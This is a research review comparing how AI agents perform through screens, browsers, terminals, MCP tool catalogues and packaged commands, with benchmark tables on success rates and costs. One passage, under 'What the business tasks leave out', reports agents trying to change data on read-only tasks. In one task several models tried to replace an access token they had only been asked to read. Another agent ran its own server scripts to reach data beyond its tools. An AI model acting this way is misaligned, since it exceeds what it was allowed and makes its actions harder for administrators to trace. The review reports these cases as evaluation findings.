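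Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from the company NeoCognition. They say the strongest agents on it succeed at least as often through the screen as through APIs, but they don't name the agents, give any scores, or say how many tasks the comparison covers.

NeoCognition has a commercial interest in the answer. In April it announced $40 million in funding to develop agents that learn on the job, and its chief executive, Yu Su, said this approach would eliminate the extensive manual customization that current models require (NeoCognition, 2026). Customers are more likely to believe this if agents can already work through ordinary screens. The result may well be right, but it needs to be tested by researchers with no commercial interest in it.

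Other recent work still favours text interfaces. *Learn from Move* (2026) cites a matched comparison in which command-line agents, once they had suitable skills, outperformed screen agents. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title.

### The same operations as buttons and as text

In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck published a much cleaner comparison. They had built software for four competitions in which an agent has to find its way around or mark objects in images. In one, the agent moves a camera through a 3D building to a place described in words. It moves and turns using on-screen buttons or keyboard shortcuts, and sees a new view after each move. In another, it asks for directions from a second language model acting as a guide.

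The researchers then offered the same operations as a text API. The model, the task and the operations stayed the same, and only the way of calling the operations changed. All scores are out of 100:

| Competition and task | What the score measures | API | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse: reach a described place | Runs that end within three metres | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| DialNav: reach a place by asking a guide | Runs that end at the destination | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
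| OpenSUN3D: mark the part of a 3D scan to use, such as a drawer handle | Precision of the marked regions | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| MeViSv2-Text: mark the objects in a video that fit a description | Accuracy of the marking, and of recognising when nothing fits | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The screen agent did better on two tasks and worse on two. It ranked first in OpenSUN3D, second in MeViSv2-Text, third in DialNav and sixth in VLNVerse, so the scores aren't close merely because both versions failed.

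The researchers don't report the number of runs or any margins of error, so it's unclear how reliable the small differences are. They say only that they used a subset of tasks from each competition's validation set, the examples that competitors use to check their systems before the final test.

For DialNav, a rough estimate of the standard error of the difference in success rates is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the fraction of runs that succeed and *n* is the number of independent runs with each interface. With *p* at about 0.65 and 100 runs each, that is 6.7 points. A four-point gap could easily be chance, and the experiment could easily miss a real advantage of ten points. A four-point gap would need roughly 1,100 runs with each interface to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Using the same tasks for both interfaces reduces the noise somewhat, but a small subset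 of tasks would still leave a lot of uncertainty.

The experiment also provides little evidence about progress over time. Aggarwal and Welleck write that they compared successive generations of Gemini Flash, Google's line of faster and cheaper models, to see whether the gap changed, but they report only one pair of scores for each task. They also did not test the most capable models, which might well be better at using a screen.

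The biggest reason for caution is that the researchers designed the screens for these tasks, which made them easier for an agent to use than most commercial websites. The screens had a control for each operation the agent needed. In DialNav, for instance, the exits from each viewpoint are numbered, and the agent clicks one to move. Each operation also finishes before the next one starts, so buttons don't move while the agent is deciding.

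Aggarwal and Welleck in effect built a dedicated interface with buttons. Their experiment is good evidence that a current model can press a well-placed button about as successfully as it can call the equivalent function. It doesn't show that the model would do as well on a page that a retailer designed for shoppers, where the equivalent of one API call might involve a search box, three filters and a second page of results.

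There was also less room for the API to help on these tasks. An agent that has to find a drawer handle presumably needs to look at a picture whichever interface it uses, whereas an agent counting commits needs no picture and can replace a long scroll with one API request.

### Equal success at unequal cost

Aggarwal and Welleck expect capable agents to succeed equally often through either interface, but say efficiency may differ. They don't report the tokens or time each interface used in their comparison. The shop experiment does, and it includes a case where browsing was more successful.

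With GPT-5 on vague requests, the browser agent completed 60% of the tasks and the MCP agent 47%. But the browser agent took 641 seconds and cost 60 cents per task, while the MCP agent took 119 seconds and cost 23 cents. Each completed task therefore cost about a dollar with the browser agent and 49 cents with the MCP agent. Whether the extra successes are worth the money and the wait depends on the task. Someone choosing a motherboard might gladly wait ten minutes for the right one, but a company that checks thousands of prices a day probably wouldn't wait that long for each one.

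The price difference may be smaller in practice. The agents in the experiment did not use prompt caching, in which a provider charges less for input that the model has recently processed. Browser agents reread a lot of earlier input, so caching would probably lower their cost. The choice of model can also affect cost more than the choice of interface. Across all tasks, browsing with GPT-5 mini cost an average of 8 cents per task, while using MCP with Claude Sonnet 4 cost 71 cents.

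### Ordinary websites

The researchers ran these tests on sites they controlled. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that most computer-use benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 were easy because their conditions were similarly controlled, with largely static environments, clean text descriptions and a small set of possible actions. The criticism applies to the shop experiment, where the browser agent read tidy accessibility trees and the researchers had no reason to block it.

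Conditions in the test were also better for the other routes than they would be on the open web. Every test shop had an MCP server and an NLWeb interface, which a real shop would have to build and maintain, and the figures above don't include that cost. RAG needs a crawler that can reach the pages, and Steiner and colleagues note that it can have trouble with sites that load their content dynamically or block crawlers. In 2024, Song and colleagues gave Amazon as an example of a site with no API for shopping. To buy something on a site like that, an agent has to use the pages, however well it does with APIs elsewhere.

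## Do agents need ready-made tools, or is a terminal or a browser enough?

Agents don't need ready-made tools for business software that has a good API. In a comparison on 729 tasks, agents with a terminal or a browser completed about three quarters. Agents with a catalogue of MCP tools completed just over a third, mostly because the catalogues lacked operations that the tasks required. Packaged commands for desktop programs also lacked necessary operations, but on those programs agents that clicked through the graphical interface did better than agents that typed commands.

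### Three agents on three business platforms

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, by Patrice Béchard and seven colleagues at the software company ServiceNow, compares three kinds of agent on three platforms. One platform is ServiceNow's own, which handles requests to a company's IT department. The others are GitLab and ERPNext, an open-source program for a company's accounts, stock and staff records. Typical tasks are reporting an incident, counting a programmer's commits and entering an invoice for a new customer.

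The MCP agent had tools from a widely used open-source server for each platform, with 83 for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext. The browser agent used Playwright's MCP server, whose tools work on any web page. The terminal agent had a shell and a place to store files, and it mostly sent requests to the platform's API with the command-line tool `curl`. All three ran on the same models, and none of them had to log in. After each run, a program checked the platform's records or the agent's answer.

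The table gives the overall success rate and the average cost of an attempt:

| Model | MCP catalogue | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

Agents succeeded about equally often with a terminal and with a browser. Each overall success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only Gemini's gap of almost nine points is clearly larger than chance would produce. With the same model, a browser agent cost two to eight times as much as a terminal agent because it had to read large accessibility trees and screenshots.

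MCP agents cost little per attempt but failed most of the time. With Sonnet 4.6, a completed task cost about $1.55 for MCP agents, $4.56 for browser agents and $0.77 for terminal agents. With Opus 4.6, MCP and terminal agents each cost about $1.50 per completed task.

### Ordering an iPad

One task was to order an iPad Pro from ServiceNow's equipment catalogue. The MCP agent found the iPad, but none of its 83 tools could place an order. It created a support ticket instead and failed the task.

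The browser agent reached the right page but had trouble working inside the iframes (pages embedded in other pages) that ServiceNow often uses. It took a long, expensive series of steps without completing the order.

The terminal agent had trouble too. It wrote the order in JSON, a text format for structured data, but got the quotation marks wrong for the shell. It also sent requests to addresses that didn't exist and got "404" errors. It got around the first problem by saving the order in a temporary file and the second by trying other addresses, and then placed the order. Its attempt cost about a tenth as much as the browser agent's failed one.

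Browser agents did better overall than the example suggests. Averaged over the four models, they succeeded on 91% of the 90 equipment orders, compared with 96% for terminal agents and 0% for MCP agents.

Terminal agents didn't need the official documentation for these tasks. When Béchard and colleagues provided it, overall success changed by less than a point with either Claude model, and sometimes the documentation did harm. In one task, ordering a standard laptop, Sonnet 4.6 without documentation found an API request called `order_now` and finished in seven calls. With documentation, it spent 12 calls reading, then followed the documented route of filling a cart and checking out. That route dropped the software options the user had asked for, so the task failed.

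This may be because ServiceNow and GitLab have a lot of public documentation, which the models had probably seen in training. On the less common ERPNext, documentation raised Sonnet's success rate from 67.6% to 72.3%, although it made no real difference to Opus. An agent using a company's in-house system would presumably need documentation more.

### Why 7 tools did better than 83

The ServiceNow server had 11 tools for managing the equipment catalogue, including one for moving items between categories, but none for ordering from it. It also had no tools for reading a dashboard or recording a piece of hardware. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 required something that no tool could do. MCP agents completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of the tasks on ServiceNow and between 45% and 49% on GitLab, although the two servers had almost the same number of tools.

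Agents with ready-made tools came closest to the other agents on ERPNext, where they had seven tools and completed between 56% and 69% of tasks, against 68% to 77% for terminal agents. The ERPNext tools are generic. With `create_document`, the agent specifies the type of record, so one tool can create a customer, an invoice or a project. If a platform has *m* operations and *n* types of record, a catalogue of narrow tools needs up to *m* × *n* entries to cover every combination, while a generic catalogue needs only *m*. Developers who write narrow tools have to anticipate each combination, and an agent can't use the ones they leave out. The ERPNext server had no tool for deleting records, but that ruled out only ten tasks.

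The platforms differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that generic tools are better. Béchard and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they kept only the 444 tasks from types of task that all three kinds of agent could in principle do. MCP agents completed between 52% and 60% of these, and terminal agents between 73% and 79%. The average gap fell from about 39 percentage points to 19, so tasks with no suitable tool accounted for roughly half of the original gap.

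Much of the rest came from tools that did only part of a job. A tool for creating incidents might accept a handful of fields where the API accepts dozens. If the task required one of the other fields, the agent could create the incident but not fill it in correctly. Coverage therefore depends on each tool's parameters as well as on which tools are available.

In the other test, the researchers replaced the catalogue with one tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`, which sends any request to the platform's API and returns the reply. The agent had no terminal, no files and no documentation, and had to write the requests from what it knew about the API:

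| Model | MCP catalogue | One API tool | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 73.5%, $0.15 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.2%, $0.25 | 78.7%, $1.22 |

In the paper's most informative result, a single API tool had twice the success rate of the catalogues and matched the terminal at between a fifth and a quarter of the cost. So the terminal agent's lead came from being free to send any request, and the terminal itself added little on these tasks. The API tool works much the same way as an MCP tool, so the results aren't evidence against MCP.

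A terminal should matter more for larger jobs. An agent with a terminal can save a long reply to a file and extract the few lines it needs, while the API tool puts every reply into the model's context. The agent can also update fifty records with a loop, while the API tool requires a separate call for each. Few of the 729 tasks were large enough to test this.

### Gaps in other catalogues

Tool catalogues are often incomplete, even when a company builds one for its own service. *From REST to MCP* (2025) counted more than 600 operations in GitHub's API but 51 tools in its official MCP server. Slack, a workplace messaging service, had over 200 API methods but 8 MCP tools. Adding the missing tools would lengthen the list, and models choose less accurately from longer lists.

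*TheMCPCompany* (2025) turns every endpoint of several services into a tool, for a total of more than 18,000. The agent sees only two tools, one that searches this collection and one that runs what the search finds. This avoids having to fit all the tools into the context, but the agent still has to search for the right one.

Making tools as general as possible doesn't suit every model. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, gave models the same simulated operations, such as locking doors and setting alarms in a smart home, as eight to ten narrow tools, four broader ones, two, or one. The models did best with four tools. Task completion was 16.4% higher than with the narrow tools and 33.6% higher than with the single tool, which the models never called in 28% of runs.

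These models were small enough to run on local devices, with at most 21 billion parameters, and the single tool was new to them. With a single tool, all the difficulty is in the arguments, because the model has to specify the operation, the device and the settings in one call. Claude could probably manage `api_call` because it had already learned the format of GitLab and ServiceNow requests.

Somewhat larger open models seem able to use an API freely. In tests by Béchard and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B completed 46% and 55% of tasks at the terminal, but only 25% and 35% in the browser and 23% and 32% with the catalogues. For these two models, the terminal was also cheaper than the browser.

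### When researchers write the catalogue for the test

Poor MCP servers could explain the results. Béchard and colleagues used existing servers without extending them, and two of the three had obvious gaps. A set of tools designed for the tasks should do better.

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, came closer to testing this. Working mostly at Microsoft, they used TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and wrote a catalogue of 60 tools to cover its services and files. They also used APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, with its existing catalogue of 20 tools. The scores below give partial credit:

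| What the agent could use | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs that call the catalogue | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and catalogue | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

Agents with only a shell scored more than 20 points higher than agents with ready-made tools on office and coding work, even when the tools were written for the benchmark. The gap was five to seven points on professional analysis, where more of the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Agents that had both did not do measurably better than agents with the shell alone.

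The second row helps to explain why. Here the model could write programs with loops and conditions, but they could act only through the catalogue. This saved tokens but did not raise the score in three of the four cases, so writing code was not enough to match the shell when the list of operations was fixed. The fixed list isn't the whole explanation, because these programs also failed fairly often, and models get a lot of practice with shells in training.

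### Where a browser is shorter, or the only way

An API doesn't always offer everything a web page does. ServiceNow lets an administrator impersonate another user to see what that person sees. The terminal agent found what looked like the right API request and got a reply reporting success, but nothing changed, because impersonation depends on state held in the browser's cookies. None of the terminal agents worked out how to copy and resend those cookies, and they failed all ten impersonation tasks with every model. Browser agents needed two clicks and succeeded 95% of the time.

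Neither kind of agent was clearly better at answering questions about dashboard charts. A browser agent can read a figure off the chart, while a terminal agent has to find the underlying records and recalculate it, and may round differently. Yet browser agents answered 36% of the dashboard questions correctly and terminal agents 39%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers found one case where the API offered no reliable way to do a task. ServiceNow customers build automated workflows by arranging steps in a visual editor called Flow Designer. A workflow might, for example, look up urgent incidents every morning and email them to a manager. A browser agent can build this in the editor, but ServiceNow's public APIs don't include a way to create it. The benchmark contains no such tasks, so this gap doesn't affect the scores.

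In the 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues, the browser agent scrolled through a list of commits on GitLab and gave up. But GitLab also displays totals for each contributor. In the newer experiment, browser agents did better than terminal agents on questions about a project (75% against 68%) because they could read such totals on the site. The terminal agents had to reconstruct them from the project's history.

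Terminal agents did better on tasks that required assembling many details. They completed 89% of ServiceNow form-filling tasks, compared with 67% for browser agents. Across the three platforms' 18 task categories, terminal agents did significantly better in four and browser agents in three, while the other 11 showed no significant difference.

### Giving an agent both

If each interface suits different tasks, an agent with both should do better than an agent with only one. On ServiceNow with Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Each agent alone completed about 73% of the tasks, and always choosing the right one would have raised that to 89%. The 89% is somewhat inflated, because two runs of the same agent would also succeed on slightly different tasks.

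With Sonnet, the combined agent fell far short of it. It completed 72.0% of all tasks, about the same as the single-interface agents, and cost $1.94 per task, more than three times as much as the terminal alone. Its instructions were to prefer the terminal for working with data, yet on ServiceNow it made 82% of its calls to the browser. To filter a list, it often made 30 to 50 browser calls to work through menus, while a terminal agent would have written the filter into a web address in a few calls.

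Opus 4.6 chose better, completing 81.4% of tasks with both interfaces, against 79.9% with only the browser and 78.7% with only the terminal. Using both cost $2.22, less than using the browser alone. The improvement in completion rate is small enough that some of it may be luck. Béchard and colleagues recommend starting with the API and opening a browser only for the kinds of task that need one. That seems sensible for limiting cost, though they didn't test a system that enforces the rule.

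### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent that starts every task from scratch has to rediscover a platform's quirks each time. Béchard and colleagues gave the terminal agent a folder where it could save notes after each task and read them before the next. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 completed 76.1% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% without them, and the average cost fell from 56 to 38 cents.

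One task was to request a change to a company's network. The API accepts only certain codes for the form's impact field. Without notes, the agent looked for the codes where it expected them and found none. After another failed search, it discovered that ServiceNow stores them with a more general type of record. With notes, it read that 1 means high, 2 medium and 3 low, and that it should put the request in a file to avoid trouble with quotation marks. It needed five calls instead of eight, and the run cost 34 cents instead of 51.

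Notes helped more where the model knew less. The agent wrote 25 files of notes about ERPNext, and its success rate there rose by 5.3 points. It wrote only two about GitLab, where its success rate rose by 1.6 points and costs went up slightly. These figures come from one model making a single pass through the tasks in one order. A different order would have given the agent different notes at different times, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

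Mak and colleagues tried something similar. They encouraged agents to write reusable tools, mostly pieces of code, and to call them in later tasks, but found no detectable gain. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can quickly write most code again, but can't guess which table holds the impact codes. The notes are in effect a small amount of dedicated preparation that the agent does itself, though somebody must first give it a place to keep them.

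### What the business tasks leave out

The ServiceNow and GitLab tasks come from benchmarks originally designed for browser agents, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't favour the terminal. But most of the 729 tasks take a handful of API requests on one platform, and they don't involve coordinating several systems or waiting for someone's approval. Longer jobs might reveal differences between the interfaces that these tasks don't.

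An average success rate also hides how unreliable an agent can be at a recurring job. The ServiceNow tasks come in 33 types, each with ten versions that use different records and values. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent succeeded on 79% of tasks but passed all ten versions of only 41% of the types, compared with 48% for the browser agent. No MCP agent passed all ten versions of any type, whichever model it used. Someone would still have to check the work of all three kinds of agent.

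The scoring also did not penalise most unwanted changes. The researchers searched the logs of tasks that only required looking something up and found attempts to change something in 9 of 465 tasks for terminal agents and 2 of 466 for MCP agents. In one of these tasks, agents using three of the four models tried to replace a news feed access token that they had only been asked to read.

A fixed catalogue of tools didn't always stop agents from improvising. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent ran its own code through a tool for creating server scripts, to reach data that no other tool exposed. Code run this way is harder for an administrator to trace than an ordinary API request.

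All eight authors work for ServiceNow, which benefits if customers automate work on its platform. They therefore have a reason to show that agents can use the platform, but no obvious reason to prefer a terminal to MCP or a browser. Mak and colleagues, who work for a different employer and tested newer models, also found that agents do better with a shell than with a catalogue of tools, though they did not test browsers.

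### Desktop programs with packaged commands

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) reported results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. It compared screen agents with command-line agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including the audio editor Audacity, the drawing program draw.io and LibreOffice. Both kinds of agent got the same instructions and starting files, and the same scripts checked their results.

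The researchers wanted to measure the effect of the interface, not general coding ability, so they restricted what the agents could do. Screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard and were not allowed to open a terminal. Command-line agents had a terminal but were allowed to change files only with commands from CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop programs as sets of commands for agents. They were not allowed to write a Python script that edited the file directly. If the packaged commands couldn't do the task, the agent was supposed to declare it infeasible. The researchers enforced these rules through the agents' instructions.

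The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. They used different models, however, and the command-line agent had the newer one. With the same model on both sides, the gap was much larger:

| Model | Screen | Packaged commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2% |

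Commands were faster, with the best command-line agent averaging 188 seconds per task and the best screen agent 456. Commands also suited some work that looks visual. One task was to create a draw.io diagram with four pages of labelled shapes. Command-line agents passed by adding pages, shapes and connectors one command at a time. All the screen agents failed, and those the researchers examined ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing.

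### What happened when researchers added the missing commands

Zhou and colleagues examined every condition that the scoring scripts could check, such as whether an audio project contains a label track, and found that the packaged commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of them. They then had GPT-5.5 read the code of both the scoring scripts and the commands, and add or repair commands where needed. It tested the new commands against the scoring scripts until they could satisfy every check. With the repaired set, the GPT-5.5 agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

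The 69.3% score is ten points above the best screen agent's, but the comparison isn't fair because the repair used the scorer's own requirements. Developers who package a program for real users don't know in advance which details will matter, and would leave some out. The score is therefore an upper bound on what this agent could score with better coverage, though a stronger model might do better with the same commands.

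The experiment also separates two causes of failure. Adding the missing commands raised the success rate by 21 percentage points. But the agent still failed 31% of the tasks when a suitable command existed for every check, so it must have chosen or combined commands badly. Success rose from 22% to 82% in note-taking and reference programs but stayed at 35% in the web browser, where the best screen agent reached 88%.

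### Commands fail in other ways than clicks

Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed runs of the best agent on each side and assigned each run a main cause. They attributed 94% of the command-line agent's failures to commands that were missing or did not work as described. In one failed run, the agent had to relabel four objects in a file from FreeCAD, a program for designing parts. The packaged command worked only with its own file format and crashed on FreeCAD's. The agent found no other permitted way to change the labels and gave up.

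Packaged commands also leave out information that a program normally supplies. Another FreeCAD task was to add a sphere and label it "Planet". When a person does this on the screen, FreeCAD gives the object the internal name "Sphere" and stores the label separately. The command-line agent's object looked fine but failed the check because its internal name was "Planet".

Carrying out a sequence of steps incorrectly or stopping too soon caused 61% of the screen agent's failures, and not finding the right menu or setting caused the other 39%. In Audacity, for example, the agent created three labels at the right times and went through an export dialog, but there was no file afterward, and the agent never checked for one.

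Unfamiliarity with the programs doesn't seem to be the main reason the screen agent failed. The researchers rewrote 176 tasks to include step-by-step directions, down to the names of menus. Average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task. The directions saved the agent some searching, but it still made mistakes while carrying them out.

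The percentages are rough, because many failures have several causes and the researchers recorded only one for each. They also counted some wrong guesses about how a program works as gaps in the commands, which raises the 94%. Even so, a developer can fix many of the command-line agent's failures for every later user by adding a command, while the screen agent's failures mostly call for a more careful model.

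### Why one experiment favours the terminal and the other the screen

Zhou's command-line agent was much more like Béchard's MCP agent than Béchard's terminal agent, because it could only choose from operations that somebody had packaged beforehand. Béchard's terminal agent could write any request that the platform's API accepts. In both experiments, the agents with a fixed list did worst, mainly because operations were missing. Adding the missing operations raised success by about 40 points on the business platforms and 21 on the desktop. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, by contrast, agents had identical operations through a screen and an API, and the scores stayed within four points of each other.

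The ban on free coding probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the software differed as well. ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext keep their data on a server and offer an API to nearly all of it. Many desktop programs have nothing comparable. In the OSWorld test of Codex and Claude Code, command-line agents could write any code they liked, yet their pass rates were 25 to 28 points lower than those of screen agents. *OpenComputer* (2026), from which Zhou and colleagues took their tasks, also found that screen agents passed more tasks than command-line agents, out of 343 desktop tasks that its authors considered suitable for both. However, Claude Code took 141 seconds per task, while GPT-5.4 took 288 on the screen.

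Even on one device, the better interface depends on the task. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that agents with only a shell beat every screen agent tested on 45 phone tasks. The researchers chose those tasks to favour the command line, and the screen agents ran on fairly small models, so the result doesn't show that shells are better for phones in general. The largest gaps came in tasks such as adding up or ranking many entries, which a shell agent can do with one database query but which require a screen agent to scroll a lot.

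Given the choice, agents often use only a terminal when it is enough for the task. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), agents doing statistical work had a full desktop with programs such as RStudio installed, but used only a shell in 183 of 240 runs. Statistics is an easy case because R and Python can do the whole analysis. Whether starting from a terminal also works for live websites and graphical programs is less settled, and is the main question in *CUAWright* (2026).

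## When the operations are identical, does it matter whether they appear as MCP tools or as commands?

The choice makes little difference to how often the strongest models succeed. In a July 2026 experiment that offered the same operations in both forms, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did about equally well with MCP tools and commands. Weaker models sometimes do much better with one form, but which one depends on the model and the task. Costs differ between the two forms even for the strongest models, and the harness can affect costs more than the interface does.

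### The dispute among developers

In 2025 and 2026, developers argued over whether to connect agents to services through MCP servers or to let them type commands. One objection to MCP is that tool descriptions take up space in the model's context before the agent has done anything. In November 2025, Zechner counted 13,700 tokens for the 21 tools of Playwright's MCP server, or 6.8% of Claude's context, and 18,000 for the 26 tools of a similar server for Chrome. The README for his own browser scripts took 225 tokens.

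These counts go out of date quickly. Willison, in *too many mcps*, cites another developer's estimate of 55,000 tokens for the 93 tools that GitHub's server had at the time. Checkly's *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?* gives 17,800 tokens for GitHub's server and 5,900 for a version of Playwright's with 48 tools. That is about 120 tokens per Playwright tool, compared with about 650 in Zechner's count. Either the descriptions got shorter or the two counts used different methods.

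The other objection is that MCP calls are hard to combine. An agent at a terminal can chain several commands in one line and keep long results out of its context, while the result of an MCP call normally enters the context before the agent can pass it to another call.

Defenders of MCP reply that typed arguments prevent mistakes and that the model doesn't have to account for how a shell treats quotation marks. The agent also takes fewer steps because it doesn't have to look up how a command works. In *MCP vs CLI Is the Wrong Fight*, Mao and Pradhan (2026) add that this should help most with a company's internal APIs, which models haven't seen in training.

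### Where "32 times more expensive" comes from

The best-known figure in the dispute comes from Scalekit's *MCP is up to 32× more expensive than CLI* (2026). Scalekit gave Claude Sonnet 4 five tasks that only involved reading from a GitHub repository. The agent had either a shell with `gh`, GitHub's CLI, or the same shell with about 800 tokens of tips, or GitHub's MCP server with its 43 tools. It attempted each task five times with each set-up. The table gives the median number of tokens per run:

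| Task | Commands | Commands with tips | MCP | MCP ÷ commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a repository's language and licence | 1,365 | 4,724 | 44,026 | 32 |
| Check a proposed change and its reviews | 1,648 | 2,816 | 32,279 | 20 |
| Find repository details and how to install the software | 9,386 | 12,210 | 82,835 | 9 |
| Summarise accepted changes by contributor | 5,010 | 6,107 | 33,712 | 7 |
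| Find the latest release and what it depends on | 8,750 | 6,860 | 37,402 | 4 |

The ratio of 32 comes from the easiest task, which takes little more than one command. In three of the five tasks, MCP added roughly 30,000 tokens, but the ratio ranged from 4 to 20 because the tasks needed different amounts of text.

A rough calculation shows why short tasks produce such large ratios. Suppose the tool descriptions take *S* tokens, each step adds *h* tokens to the history, and the harness sends everything again with each request. Over *n* requests, the history uses about *hn(n − 1)/2* input tokens, and the descriptions add *nS*. If both agents take the same number of steps, the ratio of MCP to commands is:

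*1 + 2S / (h(n − 1))*

If the tool descriptions take 15,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 tokens of history, MCP uses 31 times as many tokens as commands over two requests, 2.6 times as many over 20, and 1.5 times as many over 60. Caching should shrink the difference in price further, because the descriptions are the same in every request.

Scalekit's test also varied more than the interface. The two routes offered different sets of operations, and the model had already learned to use `gh` in training. Seven of the 25 MCP runs failed because the connection to GitHub's MCP server timed out. These failures mainly reflect the state of one server during the test, though Scalekit counts them against MCP's reliability.

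The post's monthly cost estimates don't match its token counts. The estimates for 10,000 operations are $3.20 with commands and $55.20 with MCP. At the post's quoted input price of $3 per million tokens, even the cheapest task in the table would cost about $41 for 10,000 runs.

Scalekit is building a gateway that sits between agents and MCP servers and passes on only the relevant tools, so it benefits if direct connections look expensive. It still recommends MCP for products that act for many customers, each of whom has to authorise the agent, and recommends commands for developers working on their own accounts.

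### Early tests with the same operations

A fairer test gives the agent the same operations in both forms. Zechner (2025), in *MCP vs CLI*, did this with a small program he wrote for controlling terminal programs such as debuggers. He gave it to Claude Code either as a single MCP tool or as a set of commands, with similar instructions. The agent attempted three tasks ten times with each version and succeeded in all 60 runs. The MCP runs cost $19.45 in total and the command runs $19.95.

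The MCP runs took 51 minutes in total and the command runs took 66. Zechner points out that Claude Code used a second model to check every shell command for malicious code but didn't check MCP calls, which probably explains part of the difference.

Mao and Pradhan found a larger advantage for MCP. They work at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, and they tested agents on GitHub, the project tracker Linear and a Singapore bus data service. They offered each operation both as an MCP tool and through a general command, `benchctl`, which could list, describe and call operations. Agents succeeded in 91.7% of runs with MCP and 83.3% with commands. Successful command runs used 2.9 times as many tokens and took 2.4 times as long, apparently because the agent had to browse the list, read a description and write out the arguments before it could run an operation.

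The gap in success could be due to chance. If each form had 60 runs, as in the study's first experiment, the gap is five runs. The researchers also stopped Claude Code after ten turns, which probably reduced success more with commands because those runs took more steps.

Good descriptions mattered much more than the choice of interface. On GitHub's full set of 826 operations, agents given a list of commands without descriptions succeeded 45.8% of the time. Grouping the commands alone made no difference, but adding descriptions to the groups raised success to 79.2%. In a separate experiment, adding a search command raised success from 75% to 87.5%. MCP reached 100% on the same set of operations, although with GPT-5.4 it used more tokens than commands with search.

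Descriptions matter less when the model knows the service well. Given only a web address and `curl`, with no documentation, agents succeeded on 91.7% of GitHub runs, 41.7% of Singapore bus runs and 16.7% of Linear runs. So GitHub's `gh` is an unusually favourable example for people who prefer commands.

### Fifty long tasks

Zechner's and Smithery's tasks were short. For *MCP vs. CLI*, Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) at Scale Labs, a research group at Scale AI, wrote 50 tasks that usually require 50 to 100 tool calls each. They set the tasks in two simulated businesses. One had 113 tools and about 2,000 records, files and other items, and its tasks mostly involved precise lookups and updates. The other had 140 tools and over 30,000 items, so agents had to search for evidence in many places.

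The researchers generated a command from the schema of every MCP tool, so both interfaces offered the same operations. MCP agents received the tool descriptions directly. Command-line agents received a short skill that told them where to find the program and how to look up its commands with `--help`. A language model then judged each run against 11 to 49 human-written criteria. Each model attempted every task at least four times with each interface.

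Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17.7% of the data-heavy tasks with commands and only 8.5% with MCP. On the lighter tasks, it completed 11.8% with MCP and 7.3% with commands. If the tasks were split about evenly between the two businesses, each percentage comes from roughly 100 runs, and each difference has a standard error of between four and five points. The advantage for commands on data-heavy tasks is therefore probably real, but the advantage for MCP on lighter tasks could easily be chance.

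The newer Opus 4.8 scored about the same with MCP tools and commands, and GPT-5.5 scored just slightly higher with commands. But the study's cost figures imply that both models completed only about one task in seven. When most runs fail because of poor planning or missed evidence, a moderate effect of the interface would be hard to detect.

### Why stronger models depend less on the interface

Hou and colleagues tested one explanation by running GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. They classified the criteria that the agent failed by type of error:

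| Type of error | MCP, reasoning off | Commands, reasoning off | MCP, reasoning on | Commands, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | 40% | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| Wrong tool | 20% | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| Bad query or argument | 36% | 23% | 16% | 10% |
| Invented information | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

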